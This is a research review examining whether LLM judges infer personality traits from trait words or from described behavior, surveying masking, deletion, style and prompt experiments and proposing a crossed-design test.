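The replies to Shweder and D'Andrade suggest a third view of model judges, which I'll call the meaning view. On this view, using word meaning is part of judging traits, and it becomes an error only when the judge uses it to override or invent evidence about behavior.

 

On this view, a judge can score Reply B only if it knows what "thorough" means and can recognize "found two duplicate rows" as an example. Song and colleagues' rewritten questionnaire items test this step.

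The application to models is only an analogy. Shweder and D'Andrade wrote about people who had watched others for days and then rated them from memory. A model judge has the text before it, so if it gives a score that the text doesn't support, forgetting is not the explanation. The findings about adjectives may carry over better, because researchers usually ask judges about traits, not about particular acts.

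The distinction between coding and filling in also applies here. A judge is coding when it calls a reply "thorough" for recomputing a total, since it is interpreting something in the text. If it also scores the reply high on agreeableness because thorough people sound nice, it is filling in something that isn't there. That inference could still be reasonable to the extent that the two traits go together in people, but word associations like DeBERTa's may overstate how much they do.

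Psychologists call this running together of scores a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in model judges that scored essays for several qualities, after a statistical adjustment meant to remove the essays' real differences in quality. An initial comparison put the judges' average halo at 0.26, while the human raters of one set of essays had almost none. When the judges scored the same qualities as the humans, with a single calibration for both, the result reversed:

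| Essay set | Median halo of model judges | Halo of the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human rater in either set of essays. The judges scored qualities of essays, not personality traits, so the result shows only that model judges don't always blur their scores together more than people do. The reversal also recalls Romer and Revelle's point that the recording method can produce the apparent bias.

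### What a trait claim is worth

A trait claim is evidence for a trait if those who have the trait make the claim more often than those who lack it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim if trait present) / P(claim if trait absent)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of meticulous people would call themselves meticulous in a private diary, compared with 20% of everyone else. The claim then triples the odds that the writer is meticulous, so a reader who began at 50% should move to 75%. In a job application, where perhaps 95% of meticulous people and 90% of the others would make the claim, the same reader should move only to about 51%. A judge that gives the same words equal weight in both settings must therefore be wrong in at least one.

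Sincere self-description is the strongest case for the meaning view. Someone who writes in a diary that they are hopelessly disorganized has little reason to make it up and has seen far more of their own conduct than the diary reports. A judge that ignored the claim because it contains a trait word would discard good evidence.

Even sincere claims are harder to check when they are general. Semin and Fiedler found that people think adjectives reveal the most about a person and are the most likely to start a disagreement. In their example, Bob misses school and doesn't tell the teacher the real reason. Someone who says "Bob lied" can defend the statement by describing what happened, while someone who says "Bob is dishonest" may just offer more adjectives. Likewise, a user can check a chatbot's statement that it recomputed a total, but has nothing specific to check when it says "I am meticulous."

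The practical question is whether models that make a claim act accordingly, which can be studied without settling whether models can be sincere. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared broad self-ratings, such as being "someone who is cautious", with statements about a specific task, such as intending to flip cards carefully in a card game. They tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty, sycophancy (going along with others' opinions) and implicit bias.

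When the self-ratings and the task were in the same conversation, the specific statements correlated with behavior at 0.40 on average, excluding implicit bias, where the correlation was negative. The Big Five ratings predicted essentially nothing. In people, too, broad traits seldom correlate with specific behaviors above about 0.20, while intentions reach about 0.47.

The 0.40 figure may partly reflect models staying consistent with their earlier answers in the same conversation. For sycophancy, the link collapsed when the task came in a separate conversation. The answers were also given on a rating scale, not offered unprompted in a reply. Still, the results suggest that a judge should give more weight to "I'll check each row against the invoice" than to "I'm a careful assistant", at least when predicting behavior later in the same conversation. The broad claim also has little support elsewhere.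 *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports an average correlation of just 0.09 between models' self-descriptions and human ratings of their behavior.

Boasting is a harder case, because the claim is weak evidence for the trait it names but boasting is itself an act. Newcomb's observers recorded telling others about one's past exploits as one sign of extraversion. A judge that reads "I'm the most organized person you'll ever meet" could reasonably raise its score for extraversion, lower its score for agreeableness, which includes modesty, and leave conscientiousness nearly unchanged. Someone who boasts of being modest gives evidence against the trait they claim. A judge that matched words would count the boast as evidence of modesty, and one that ignored trait words would miss the boast. To recognize it, a judge has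 to understand both what the words mean and what the speaker is doing with them.

A model's claim to have a trait is the weakest evidence of that trait when the model has been told to adopt it. If a company's prompt instructs a chatbot to be meticulous, it may call itself meticulous whether or not it checks anything. The claim is then almost as likely without the trait as with it, so by Bayes' rule it mainly shows that the chatbot has picked up the instruction.

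*The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested whether such instructions affect models' behavior as well as their self-ratings. The researchers gave models a persona with a particular trait, then tried to tell from the results whether a model had the persona or its default settings. They could do so reliably from the models' self-ratings, under all three ways of writing the prompt, but not from their behavior on tests of sycophancy and risk-taking. Kocielnik and colleagues similarly found that personas made self-ratings steadier across conversations but did not make behavior match those ratings.

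A chatbot's claim about itself can still help a developer check whether it presents itself as instructed. To judge the chatbot's conduct, the judge would need to see the instruction so that it could discount the claim, as an audience discounts what an actor says in a role. A judge that sees only the reply can't tell whether the word "meticulous" came from the prompt.

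## Do scores survive when words are removed?

To test whether a judge relies on trait words, one can delete them and have the judge score the text again. The three views predict different results as long as the behavior stays in the text.

If judges respond only to trait vocabulary, the score should drop to about the level of a text with no sign of the trait, or part of the way there on the weaker version of that view. If judges read behavior as observers do, the score should hardly change. On the meaning view, the result depends on what the deleted words contributed. Deleting "meticulous" from a reply that recomputes a total should barely change the score, because the checking is still in the reply. But the score should change a lot if "I'm hopelessly disorganized" is deleted from a diary entry about a film, because nothing else in the entry bears on conscientiousness.

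Two experiments come close to this test, but neither deleted the trait words while leaving the described behavior unchanged. Both also focused on how accurately the judge's labels matched the writers' questionnaire results, and that accuracy can stay the same even when the scores change.

### Masking most of the content

In *LEX-EC*, Brittany Harbison and Ashok Goel of Georgia Tech asked five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) to label writers as high or low on each of the Big Five traits. The correct labels came from a Big Five questionnaire that all the writers had filled in.

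| Text | Writers | Average words | Average words after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays on whatever came to mind | 2,468 | 672 | 471 |
| Graduate students' introductions on a course forum | 226 | 89 | 54 |
| Single Facebook statuses | 164 | 17 | 10 |

Harbison and Goel then masked the texts and had models label them again. The mask keeps three kinds of material:

- function words such as "I", "the" and "not", along with punctuation and emoji
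- words from chosen categories of a word list called Empath, most of them emotional (joy, anger, timidity, warmth) and a few about thinking (confusion, anticipation)
- words that another list, the NRC Emotion Lexicon, marks as positive, negative or linked to one of six emotions

An underscore replaces everything else, including numbers, and consecutive underscores become one. In one essay, "I'm living my life the way I want to" became "I'm _ my _ the _ I _ to". The words "perfect", "happy" and "stupid" remained elsewhere in the same passage.

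The table shows the main correlations between the models' labels and the questionnaire labels.

| Text and model | Trait | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-5.4-mini | Openness | 0.168 | 0.158 |
| | Conscientiousness | 0.220 | 0.121 |
| | Extraversion | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| | Agreeableness | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| | Neuroticism | 0.115 | 0.083 |
| Introductions, GPT-4o-mini | Extraversion | 0.226 | 0.062 |
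| Facebook, GPT-4o | Conscientiousness | 0.163 | 0.088 |
| | Neuroticism | 0.184 | −0.058 |

Conscientiousness lost almost half of its correlation in the essays, while Agreeableness lost nothing. Extraversion nearly disappeared in the introductions.

### How much there was to lose

All of these correlations were weak before masking. About half of the essay writers are high on each trait, so guessing gets about half of the labels right. For Conscientiousness, GPT-5.4-mini got about 61% right before masking and about 56% after, or roughly 125 fewer correct labels across 2,468 essays. Other models are not much better at this task. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) tested GPT-4 and four small open models on high/low labels, and none of them beat the strongest systems from before large language models.

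Chance can account for some of the drops when correlations are this low. Harbison and Goel test whether each correlation differs from zero, but not whether each drop does. By a rough calculation, the difference between two such correlations has a standard error of at most about 0.03 for the full set of essays. The drop of 0.099 for Conscientiousness is more than three times that, but the drop of 0.040 for Extraversion could easily be noise.

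The introductions are a much smaller sample, with a standard error of up to about 0.09, so even the fall from 0.226 to 0.062 isn't conclusive by itself. Harbison and Goel ran five models with two prompts each, and among those ten combinations this was the second-largest fall in the correlation for Extraversion, where the median fall was 0.078. Seven of the ten correlations were statistically significant before masking and two afterward. This makes a real effect more likely, although all ten combinations used the same 226 introductions and could share the same sampling error.

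Removing words from the introductions could lower the scores for the other traits only slightly. Between 84% and 90% of the students were high on Openness, Conscientiousness and Agreeableness, and some models gave every student the same label. Claude Haiku did so for Agreeableness with both prompts.

The Facebook results are even weaker. Only four of 50 correlations were significant before masking, and chance alone would produce two or three. After masking, the average status update had ten words left, about two of them from the emotional and cognitive lists.

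### What the mask removes

This mask removes most ordinary verbs and nouns, which people need to report what they did, and keeps many words that describe what someone is like. A test of the vocabulary view would instead need to delete trait words and keep descriptions of behavior.

Harbison and Goel publish the categories on their list but not the words in each. The Empath categories include timidity, nervousness, irritability, sympathy and warmth, so "timid", "nervous", "irritable", "sympathetic" and "warm" probably all remain.

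The NRC list adds many words that merely sound good or bad. Mohammad's *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons* describes it as 14,182 words that crowdworkers marked for positive and negative tone and for eight emotions. A filtered version, Quantargo's *NRC Sentiment Polarity Table*, has 5,468 positive or negative words. Trait adjectives that carry a clear value judgment, such as "kind" and "reliable", are therefore likely to be kept too. It is harder to predict whether more neutral ones, such as "talkative" and "organized", will be. The list also links some plain nouns to emotions, such as "stone" to anger, so a few words are kept for no good reason.

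In the two spreadsheet replies, the mask would probably leave "dependable" in Reply A but reduce "I recomputed the total" in Reply B to something like "I _ the _". If a judge then gave Reply B a lower score, the cause would be the missing behavior. A drop after this kind of masking is therefore not evidence that a judge relies on trait adjectives.

The mask also affects the five traits unequally, which could explain why Agreeableness held up better than Conscientiousness. It keeps swear words and words for sympathy, affection and anger, which are close to what Agreeableness is about. Conscientiousness shows up in deadlines, lists and finished homework, and the mask deletes most words for those. Harbison and Goel similarly suggest that Conscientiousness depends more on content words. If so, the stable result for Agreeableness could even fit the vocabulary view, since the model did just as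 well with mostly function words and emotional vocabulary.

Several other features of the experiment make a drop hard to interpret:

- There was no comparison in which the experimenters masked the same number of words at random. The mask removed 30% of the words in the essays and about 40% in the other texts, and losing that much text could lower accuracy whatever the words were.
- A page full of underscores is unlike most of what models read in training, as Harbison and Goel acknowledge.
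- The essays are public, so models may have seen some of them along with the correct labels. Masking would make a memorized essay harder to recognize. The introductions were private, which rules this out for them.
- The figures for essays and introductions in the table come from a prompt that told the model to judge "based only on writing style, word choice, and language patterns". A judge with that instruction may depend on vocabulary more than one with an ordinary prompt.

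After masking, GPT-5.4-mini's labels still had a detectable correlation with all five traits in the essays, so some information about personality that models can use remains even when a reader can hardly tell what the writer did. This is hard to reconcile with a strict form of the observer view, in which models judge personality only from reported conduct.

### Explanations as evidence

A simpler approach is to ask the judge why it chose a label. Harbison and Goel had GPT-4o-mini explain its Extraversion labels for the 226 introductions. One prompt asked for a justification with quotations from the text, and the other told the model to go by language patterns. One annotator then sorted the explanations by whether they were about language or emotional tone, the writer's background or topics, or both.

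The share of explanations that were linguistic rose from 50.0% with the basic prompt to 67.7% with the linguistic prompt. The share that mentioned background or topics fell from 50.0% to 31.9%, but the linguistic prompt had told the model not to use these at all.

The kind of explanation had little to do with whether the label was right:

| Explanation | Basic prompt: number | Basic prompt: correct labels | Linguistic prompt: number | Linguistic prompt: correct labels |
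|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | 113 | 60% | 153 | 57% |
| Background or topic | 77 | 62% | 54 | 54% |
| Both | 36 | 53% | 18 | 39% |

The 39% in the last row is only seven of 18 explanations, so the row may look worse than it is. Sports and fitness came up 14 times in explanations for correct "high" labels and 14 times in explanations for incorrect ones.

The labels themselves were poor. With the linguistic prompt, 124 of the 226 were correct, whereas calling every student low on Extraversion would have gotten 127 right. (The correlation was still positive because the model's main mistake was apparently to call too many students high.)

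Sorting the explanations also takes judgment. GPT-4o-mini explained one "low" label by saying that the student wrote about academic interests and not social interactions. The annotator counted this explanation as linguistic, but it could just as well count as a topic. A second annotator would have shown how often people disagree about such cases.

Even perfectly sorted explanations couldn't show what the judge based its label on. A model can write a plausible reason for either label, because most introductions contain something sociable and something reserved. The output format here put the label before the justification, so the model had probably committed to an answer before it wrote its reason. Asking for linguistic reasons produced more of them, but that doesn't show that the labels came to depend more on language.

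The reason a model gives sometimes contradicts its conclusion. Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *PsyTEx*, asked ChatGPT to find evidence of a "lack of empathy" in people's writing. It chose a passage in which someone "felt deeply" for their father's pain, and explained that the writer shows empathy.

An explanation is more useful as a hypothesis to test. If a judge labels a student extraverted and the explanation cites playing sports, a researcher can delete the mention of sports and see whether the label changes.

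### Deleting what the model considers relevant

Bhandarkar and colleagues did something like this on a large scale. They asked a model to list criteria for recognizing a trait in writing. For Conscientiousness, one model's list included planning, dependability and punctuality. The same model then picked out the passages in each text that matched its criteria. The experimenters deleted those passages, and the model judged the writer twice, once from the original text and once from what remained.

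They tested GPT-4o and four smaller open models on the same collection of essays that Harbison and Goel used. If the models based their labels on the passages they had picked out, deleting them should have made the labels less accurate and shifted them toward "low". Average accuracy hardly changed:

| Model | Original text | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 57% |
| Llama 3 | 55% | 54% |
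| OpenChat | 55% | 51% |
| Phi-3 | 54% | 56% |
| Mistral | 52% | 54% |

Bhandarkar and colleagues conclude that the presence or absence of relevant text has little effect on the models' evaluations. For GPT-4o, their own figures point the other way. They report how many of the truly high and truly low writers the model labeled correctly, and from this one can work out roughly how many writers it called high:

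| Trait | Called high, original | Called high, after deletion | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 85% | 36% | 55% | 60% |
| Conscientiousness | 61% | 11% | 60% | 54% |
| Extraversion | 59% | 24% | 59% | 55% |
| Agreeableness | 67% | 43% | 59% | 57% |
| Neuroticism | 91% | 76% | 53% | 57% |

GPT-4o's labels changed a great deal after the deletions, but average accuracy doesn't show this. The model labeled more of the writers low in a trait correctly and more of the writers high in it incorrectly, and the two effects canceled out. For Openness, accuracy improved because the model had originally labeled far too many people as open.

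The other models' labels shifted less consistently. OpenChat also shifted toward "low", but Mistral rated more writers high on four of the five traits after the passages it had marked as evidence were removed. Some of this is probably instability. When Bhandarkar and colleagues shuffled the order of the traits in the prompt, the open models kept only about 60% of their labels on a sample of 100 essays. The models' output was also partly random, so repeating the same prompt would have changed some labels. GPT-4o wasn't included in the shuffling test, but random changes would not move its Conscientiousness labels so heavily in one direction.

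On a second collection of texts, the models gave scores from 1 to 5. When words were removed, GPT-4o's typical error rose from 0.84 to 1.34 points for Openness, from 1.11 to 1.50 for Conscientiousness and from 1.26 to 1.59 for Extraversion, but did not change for Neuroticism.

GPT-4o's judgments therefore depend on passages it identifies as relevant to the trait, and not just on general style. But a passage can match "punctuality" because the writer claims to be punctual or because the writer describes arriving 20 minutes early for an exam. The deletions removed both kinds of passage, so all three views predict a drop.

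GPT-4o nearly always chose "low" when evidence was missing. If an essay shows no sign of planning or punctuality, a reader can infer little about the writer's conscientiousness, and the sensible answer would often be "can't tell", but the prompt allowed only "high" or "low". A judge that treats missing evidence as a sign of a low trait will react strongly to any deletion, whether the deleted passage contained trait words or described behavior.

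### A deletion test that would separate the views

A better test would take texts that contain both trait words and behavior, and delete each separately. Song and colleagues did part of this when they rewrote questionnaire items without trait words, but the items were single sentences and the models weren't judging anyone's writing.

One could start with the trait words in *Personality Trait Descriptors*, by Condon, Coughlin and Weston, which lists 2,818 English adjectives, including the 1,710 that Goldberg had studied. Because the list contains only adjectives, it would miss "I'm a perfectionist" and "I never let anyone down". It would also flag words that don't describe a person, such as "warm" in "a warm day". People would have to check each deletion and remove whole clauses where necessary, because "I am and I recomputed the total" would look strange to a judge for reasons unrelated to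 personality. They would also have to leave out texts in which the same words both name a trait and perform an act, such as a boast.

Each text would then have four versions. The table gives the predicted score relative to the original for a text that shows a high level of the trait.

| Version | Only vocabulary matters | Judges read behavior | Word meaning is evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait words deleted, behavior kept | Large drop | Little change | Little change if the behavior is clear |
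| Behavior deleted, trait words kept | Little change | Large drop | Drop, smaller if the claim is credible |
| Both deleted | Large drop | Large drop | Large drop |
| Same amount of unrelated text deleted | Little change | Little change | Little change |

The last version is the control that both experiments lacked. The judge should also see the context, such as the user's request and the spreadsheet, and be able to answer "can't tell".

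It is better to measure the change in each text's score than the scores' correlation with a questionnaire, because this makes the test much more sensitive. If a judge's scores on a five-point scale vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 when it scores the same text repeatedly, and the deletion affects all texts about equally, the average change over 100 texts would have a standard error of about 0.5 × √2 / √100, or 0.07 points. An average drop of a quarter of a point would be easy to detect, whereas Harbison and Goel needed thousands of essays to detect a halved correlation.

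The weaker vocabulary view is harder to tell apart from the meaning view, because both allow trait words and behavior to contribute to the score. On the weaker vocabulary view, trait words simply add to the score, so deleting "I'm very organized" should lower it by about the same amount in a private diary, a job application and a reply from a chatbot instructed to sound organized. On the meaning view, the judge weighs the claim as evidence, so the deletion should lower the score most in the diary and almost not at all in the chatbot's reply, if the judge can see the instructions.

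Human readers should score the same versions. If deleting "I'm very organized" from a job application lowered the scores they gave as much as it lowered the judge's, the judge would be giving the claim too much weight, but no more than people do.

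## Do scores rise when trait words or style are added?

Adding words to a text is in some ways a cleaner test than deleting them, because all the evidence in the original text remains. For example, a researcher could add "I'm a meticulous and dependable assistant" to a chatbot's reply about a spreadsheet and have the judge score both versions. Under the vocabulary view, the longer version should score higher. Under the observer view, it should score about the same, and under the meaning view, it should score higher only to the extent that the claim is believable.

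A search of preprints from mid-2024 onward found no experiment that tests whether adding trait words or style raises personality scores, though one may exist in a psychology journal. The closest evidence comes from experiments that add other kinds of sentences, change a speaker's style, or change the judge's prompt.

### Sentences added to unchanged answers

In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between two answers to a question. The experimenters put a one-sentence label before each answer, such as one saying whether a person or a language model had written it, without changing the answers. Swapping these two labels lowered how often GPT-4o chose the first answer from 45% to 41%, and how often Gemini did from 56% to 50%. Swapping labels about how recent the answers were had larger effects, of 16 and 22 percentage points.

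*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) similarly found that judges mostly gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as another model's, regardless of its actual source.

Merely attaching a statement to a text can therefore change a judge's verdict. But these statements were about the text's source, and their effects vary too much to estimate how many points the word "meticulous" would add.

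In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) studied a difference closer to that between naming a trait and acting on it. Five models wrote replies tailored to facts about real users. Some replies stated the fact, with openings like "Given your interest in machine learning", and others did not mention it. Three people and the same five models then compared each tailored reply with a generic one on a five-point scale.

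People gave almost the same ratings whether or not a reply mentioned the fact, with an average difference of 0.03 points. GPT-5.4 rated replies that mentioned it 0.07 points lower and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower, while several open models rated them higher. If judges differ this much over trait claims too, we could infer little about one judge from another's results.

Models that mentioned facts more often in their own replies also tended to reward mentions more when judging, with a rank correlation of 0.90. With only five models, chance would produce a correlation this strong, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. A model that often calls itself thorough might likewise favor replies that do the same. However, the study did not compare otherwise identical replies with and without mentions, so the replies with mentions may have differed in other ways.

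### Emotional and rational style

*Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* changed how a speaker was told to talk. GPT-5.2 played one side of a ten-turn conversation, with at most 40 words per turn. Its prompt combined three things:

- a personality: high on one of the Big Five, described with a list of adjectives, or nothing specified
- a role: chat partner, salesperson or customer in an electronics store
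- a style: a request to be "as emotional as possible" or "as rational as possible", or no request

The researchers generated 20 English conversations for each of the 54 combinations, 1,080 in all, and another 1,080 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored the speaker from 1 to 5 on each trait.

Style changed the scores even when the prompt assigned no trait. In casual English chat, the emotional style raised Agreeableness and lowered Conscientiousness and Emotional Stability (the reverse of Neuroticism). The rational style raised Conscientiousness and lowered Extraversion and Openness.

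The table gives the effect sizes in English as omega-squared (ω²), an estimate of the share of variation in scores that a factor accounts for. Each row compares conversations whose prompt specified that trait with conversations whose prompt specified no trait.

| Trait scored | Trait instruction, chat only | Style, chat only | Style, all three roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.730 | 0.055 | 0.040 |
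| Conscientiousness | 0.065 | 0.638 | 0.408 |
| Extraversion | 0.329 | 0.197 | 0.274 |
| Agreeableness | 0.095 | 0.454 | 0.402 |
| Neuroticism | 0.731 | 0.072 | 0.052 |

In casual chat, asking GPT-5.2 to sound emotional or rational affected Conscientiousness scores almost ten times as much as telling it to be "efficient, organized, planful, reliable, responsible, and thorough". The comparison favors style, however, because the styles ran from one extreme to the other, while the trait instruction only ran from GPT-5.2's default to high. Including an instruction to be careless would probably have increased the trait's relative effect. GPT-5.2 may also sound fairly conscientious by default, which would leave little room for scores to rise.

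When o3-mini rescored the English conversations, its averages for the 54 combinations typically differed from Gemini's by 0.30 points for Agreeableness and 0.53 for Conscientiousness. This is reasonable agreement, but it does not show whether style had the same effect on o3-mini's scores.

#### Surface cue or part of the trait?

The styles clearly differed in more than wording, so these results can't be taken as support for the vocabulary view. In a sample conversation in the emotional style, the speaker, Alice, says she has felt lonely for weeks and that "No one would notice if I disappeared." She asks her friend to stay with her while she texts her sister. In the rational style, Alice helps the same friend plan a Monday. She ranks the tasks by deadline, impact and effort, and schedules checkpoints at 11:00 and 16:00.

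A human observer would probably also find the second Alice more organized and the first more distressed. Neither conversation relies on trait words, and drawing up a plan is a clear example of conscientious behavior. Asking for a style changed what Alice did as well as how she talked, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The effect of emotional style also depended on the role. When the prompt told the speaker to be conscientious, emotional style lowered the Conscientiousness score in casual chat but not in the store. The salesperson and customer had a microwave to sell or buy, and that task may have kept the conversation orderly even when the style was emotional.

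Whether style should count depends on the trait. Extraversion includes positive emotion and Neuroticism includes anxiety, so a speaker's emotional tone is direct evidence for both. Conscientiousness doesn't include sounding rational. An accountant who writes "Oh no, two duplicate rows!!" has checked the sheet just as carefully as one who reports the same rows in a flat tone, so a judge would be wrong to give the first a lower Conscientiousness score.

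Language conventions also affect scores. Emotional chat lowered Emotional Stability scores less in Japanese than in English. This could be because GPT-5.2 wrote differently in Japanese or because Gemini rated Japanese text differently.

Style can also vary with trait when nobody asks for a style. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, agents told to be agreeable scored more than twice as high on a count of positive emotion words as agents told to be disagreeable, in all four settings tested. To find out whether a judge infers traits from tone rather than from actions, researchers would have to rewrite the same reply in different tones and have people confirm that each version still reports the same actions.

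### What the prompt tells the judge to look for

The judge's instructions in the style experiment may have increased the effect. They called for an evaluation of "observed behavior", but also named tone, word choice and interaction style as the primary source. They described Neuroticism partly as "negative emotional expression", so a judge that gave lower Emotional Stability scores for emotional wording was arguably following them.

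Other researchers' prompts direct judges to quite different evidence. Geng and colleagues used a nearly minimal prompt. The judge gets the situation, the response and the names of the two ends of a scale, such as joyful and miserable, and returns a number from 0 to 100. The prompt doesn't define what counts as evidence. The responses apparently contained some, since people saw a clear end of the scale in 79% of the responses they checked.

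In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how models take on characters such as a bard or a consultant. Their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, used three labels to rate how well a response expressed a named role. A response is "fully role-playing" if the model takes on the role and does not mention being an AI, and "somewhat role-playing" if the model still identifies as an AI but shows some attributes of the role. What the model says about itself therefore helps decide the label. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model has dropped its usual identity, but it would be a poor way to test whether a chatbot is careful.

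In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explicitly included keywords in the judging prompt. They studied how one model can pick up another's quirks by training on its seemingly unrelated output, such as lists of numbers. To check whether a model had become more like a pirate, they gave GPT-5.4-nano the model's answers from before and after training, along with a list of words including "matey", "ahoy", "plunder" and "doubloons". Under the prompt, either more words of this sort or a shift in tone counts as evidence.

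The method suits its purpose, since a pirate persona is mostly a way of talking and the trained models gave answers like "Ahoy, me hearties!" But neither kind of evidence covers conduct. A model that calmly proposed boarding a merchant vessel and robbing its crew would use none of the listed words and might not sound like a pirate. The same template with keywords for conscientiousness would favor Reply A over Reply B.

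Some prompts mix the two approaches. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) asked its judge to list clues before scoring a text. The suggested clues were keywords and phrases, followed by context and meaning. The judge could also answer that the trait was not distinguishable.

### Adding trait descriptions to the prompt

*Mind Reading or Misreading?* tests the effect of adding trait words to the prompt instead of the text. Four small open models labeled writers high or low on each trait, once with each of two prompts. The simple prompt gave little more than the trait's name. The enriched prompt added a description of the trait, a list of typical characteristics, and adjectives for both the high and the low end.

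The enriched prompt nearly eliminated unusable answers. With the simple prompt, the model Phi-3 failed to give a valid label for more than 80% of the essays. But the extra material also made the models more likely to answer "high". Recall usually rose for writers who were high on the trait and fell for writers who were low on it.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B on Openness, from the posts of about 250 Facebook users, are a striking case:

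| | Simple prompt | Enriched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| High writers labeled high | 61% | 82% |
| Low writers labeled low | 53% | 18% |
| Overall accuracy | 59% | 63% |

With the enriched prompt, Llama gave a "high" label to 82% of the writers who were high on Openness and 82% of those who were low, so its labels no longer distinguished the two groups. Accuracy still rose because 70% of the writers were high on Openness, though labeling everyone high would have been even more accurate.

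The bias toward "high" sometimes helped. Mistral had labeled too few Facebook users agreeable, and the enriched prompt brought its F1 to about 0.6 for both the high and low groups, the most balanced result in the study.

One explanation is that more trait words in the prompt give a judge more chances to find a match in the text. Another is that the prompt told the models to answer "high" if the text reflected a long list of characteristics, but gave no equally long list for "low". The experimenters added all the material at once, so we can't tell which part caused the bias. Testing the adjectives and the list of characteristics separately would help show which part did.

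### Verdicts predicted from the rubric alone

A rubric is the written criterion that a judge applies to a text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) asked how well one can predict a judge's verdict from the rubric without seeing the text. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, decide whether answers to health and research questions met specific criteria, then trained a classifier to predict these pass-or-fail verdicts from the wording of the criteria.

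The classifier did better than chance, with results above 0.5 on standard measures and sometimes above 0.8. This alone is no reason to distrust the judge, because even a perfect judge's verdicts would reflect that some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, an answer is more likely to mention a drug than to give its exact starting dose.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests, with more worrying results. In the first, another model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge changed its verdict correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, the researchers kept the answer the same and replaced the criterion with its opposite. The judge changed its verdict correctly in 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. Bad rewrites may explain some failures, although the researchers inspected the pairs by hand.

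These results don't specifically support the vocabulary view. Bagaria and colleagues conclude that the predictable part of the verdicts can't be reduced to keywords, and a stronger judge might do much better. But they suggest an easy check for trait judges, which is to ask how careful a reply is and then, in a separate conversation, how careless it is. A judge that gives 80 out of 100 for careful should give roughly 20 for careless. If it gives 80 again, the score is little evidence of how careful the reply is.

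### Crossing trait words with behavior

The decisive experiment would vary trait words and behavior independently, using four versions of each text. For the spreadsheet example, the versions might look like this (the scores are invented).

| | No trait words | Trait words |
|---|---|---|
| **No careful behavior** | "Here's your sheet. The total is at the bottom." Score: 20 | The same, plus "I'm meticulous and dependable." Score: 60 |
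| **Careful behavior** | "I recomputed the total, found two duplicate rows, and couldn't resolve one figure." Score: 45 | The same, plus "I'm meticulous and dependable." Score: 80 |

The average effect of the trait words is the mean of two differences, one for the replies without careful behavior and one for the replies with it. The effect of behavior works the same way:

word effect = [(60 − 20) + (80 − 45)] / 2 = 37.5

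behavior effect = [(45 − 20) + (80 − 60)] / 2 = 22.5

With these scores, both strict views would be wrong, because the judge responds to both vocabulary and behavior. If it responded to only one, the other would have an effect of zero. The table also shows whether one factor changes the effect of the other. Here, trait words add slightly less when careful behavior is present, 35 points instead of 40.

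How much trait words and behavior each raise this judge's scores depends on the texts, so the comparison doesn't show that words generally matter more. Five adjectives would probably add more points than two, and finding ten errors would probably add more than finding two duplicate rows. The comparison between style and trait instructions had the same weakness.

Human ratings provide a standard for the judge's scores. Suppose people read the same four replies and gave average scores (also invented) of 20 for neither, 30 for words only, 60 for behavior only and 70 for both. Their word effect would be 10 and their behavior effect 40. The judge would then be giving nearly four times as much weight to the words as people do, and just over half as much to the behavior. Each person should read only one version of a reply, since anyone who saw all four would guess the purpose of the study. The judge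 should likewise score each version in a separate conversation.

A fifth version would help distinguish word matching from weighing claims. It would contain the trait word but no trait claim, as in "For the tax return, you'll need a meticulous accountant." A higher score for this version would suggest that the judge is matching words, since the added sentence contains no claim to weigh.

The researchers should also run the test with and without showing the judge the spreadsheet. When the judge can see errors the chatbot missed, adding "I'm meticulous" should not raise the score. The test should cover several kinds of conversation, because *Personality Expression Across Contexts* found that its judge separated high from low trait levels less clearly in negotiations and emotional conversations than in small talk.

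The experiment doesn't need to be very large. If scores within each version vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, 100 separate texts per version would give each average effect a standard error of 1 point. The 5-point difference between 40 and 35 would have a standard error of 2 points, so it would be detectable too.

### Length, fluency and quality

Adding a sentence makes a reply longer, and some judges are sensitive to length. Contreras found that model judges' ratings of a reply's verbosity correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Verbosity ratings should track length, but when judges track it this closely, length may also affect their other scores. The versions without trait words should therefore get a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "I'm available on weekdays and weekends." The versions without careful behavior need similar filler,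 perhaps a description of what the columns contain.

Fluency is harder to match. A sentence of self-praise at the end of a short reply can sound abrupt, and the judge may lower the score for that. Before the experiment, people could rate how natural each version sounds, and the researchers could rewrite the awkward ones. Including some deliberately incoherent text would also help. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) used passages of random words as a control when measuring traits, and had people evaluate texts by the same procedure as the models. A random passage that happened to contain "meticulous", "organized" and "thorough" should not get a high score for Conscientiousness, and if it did, the judge would only be matching words.

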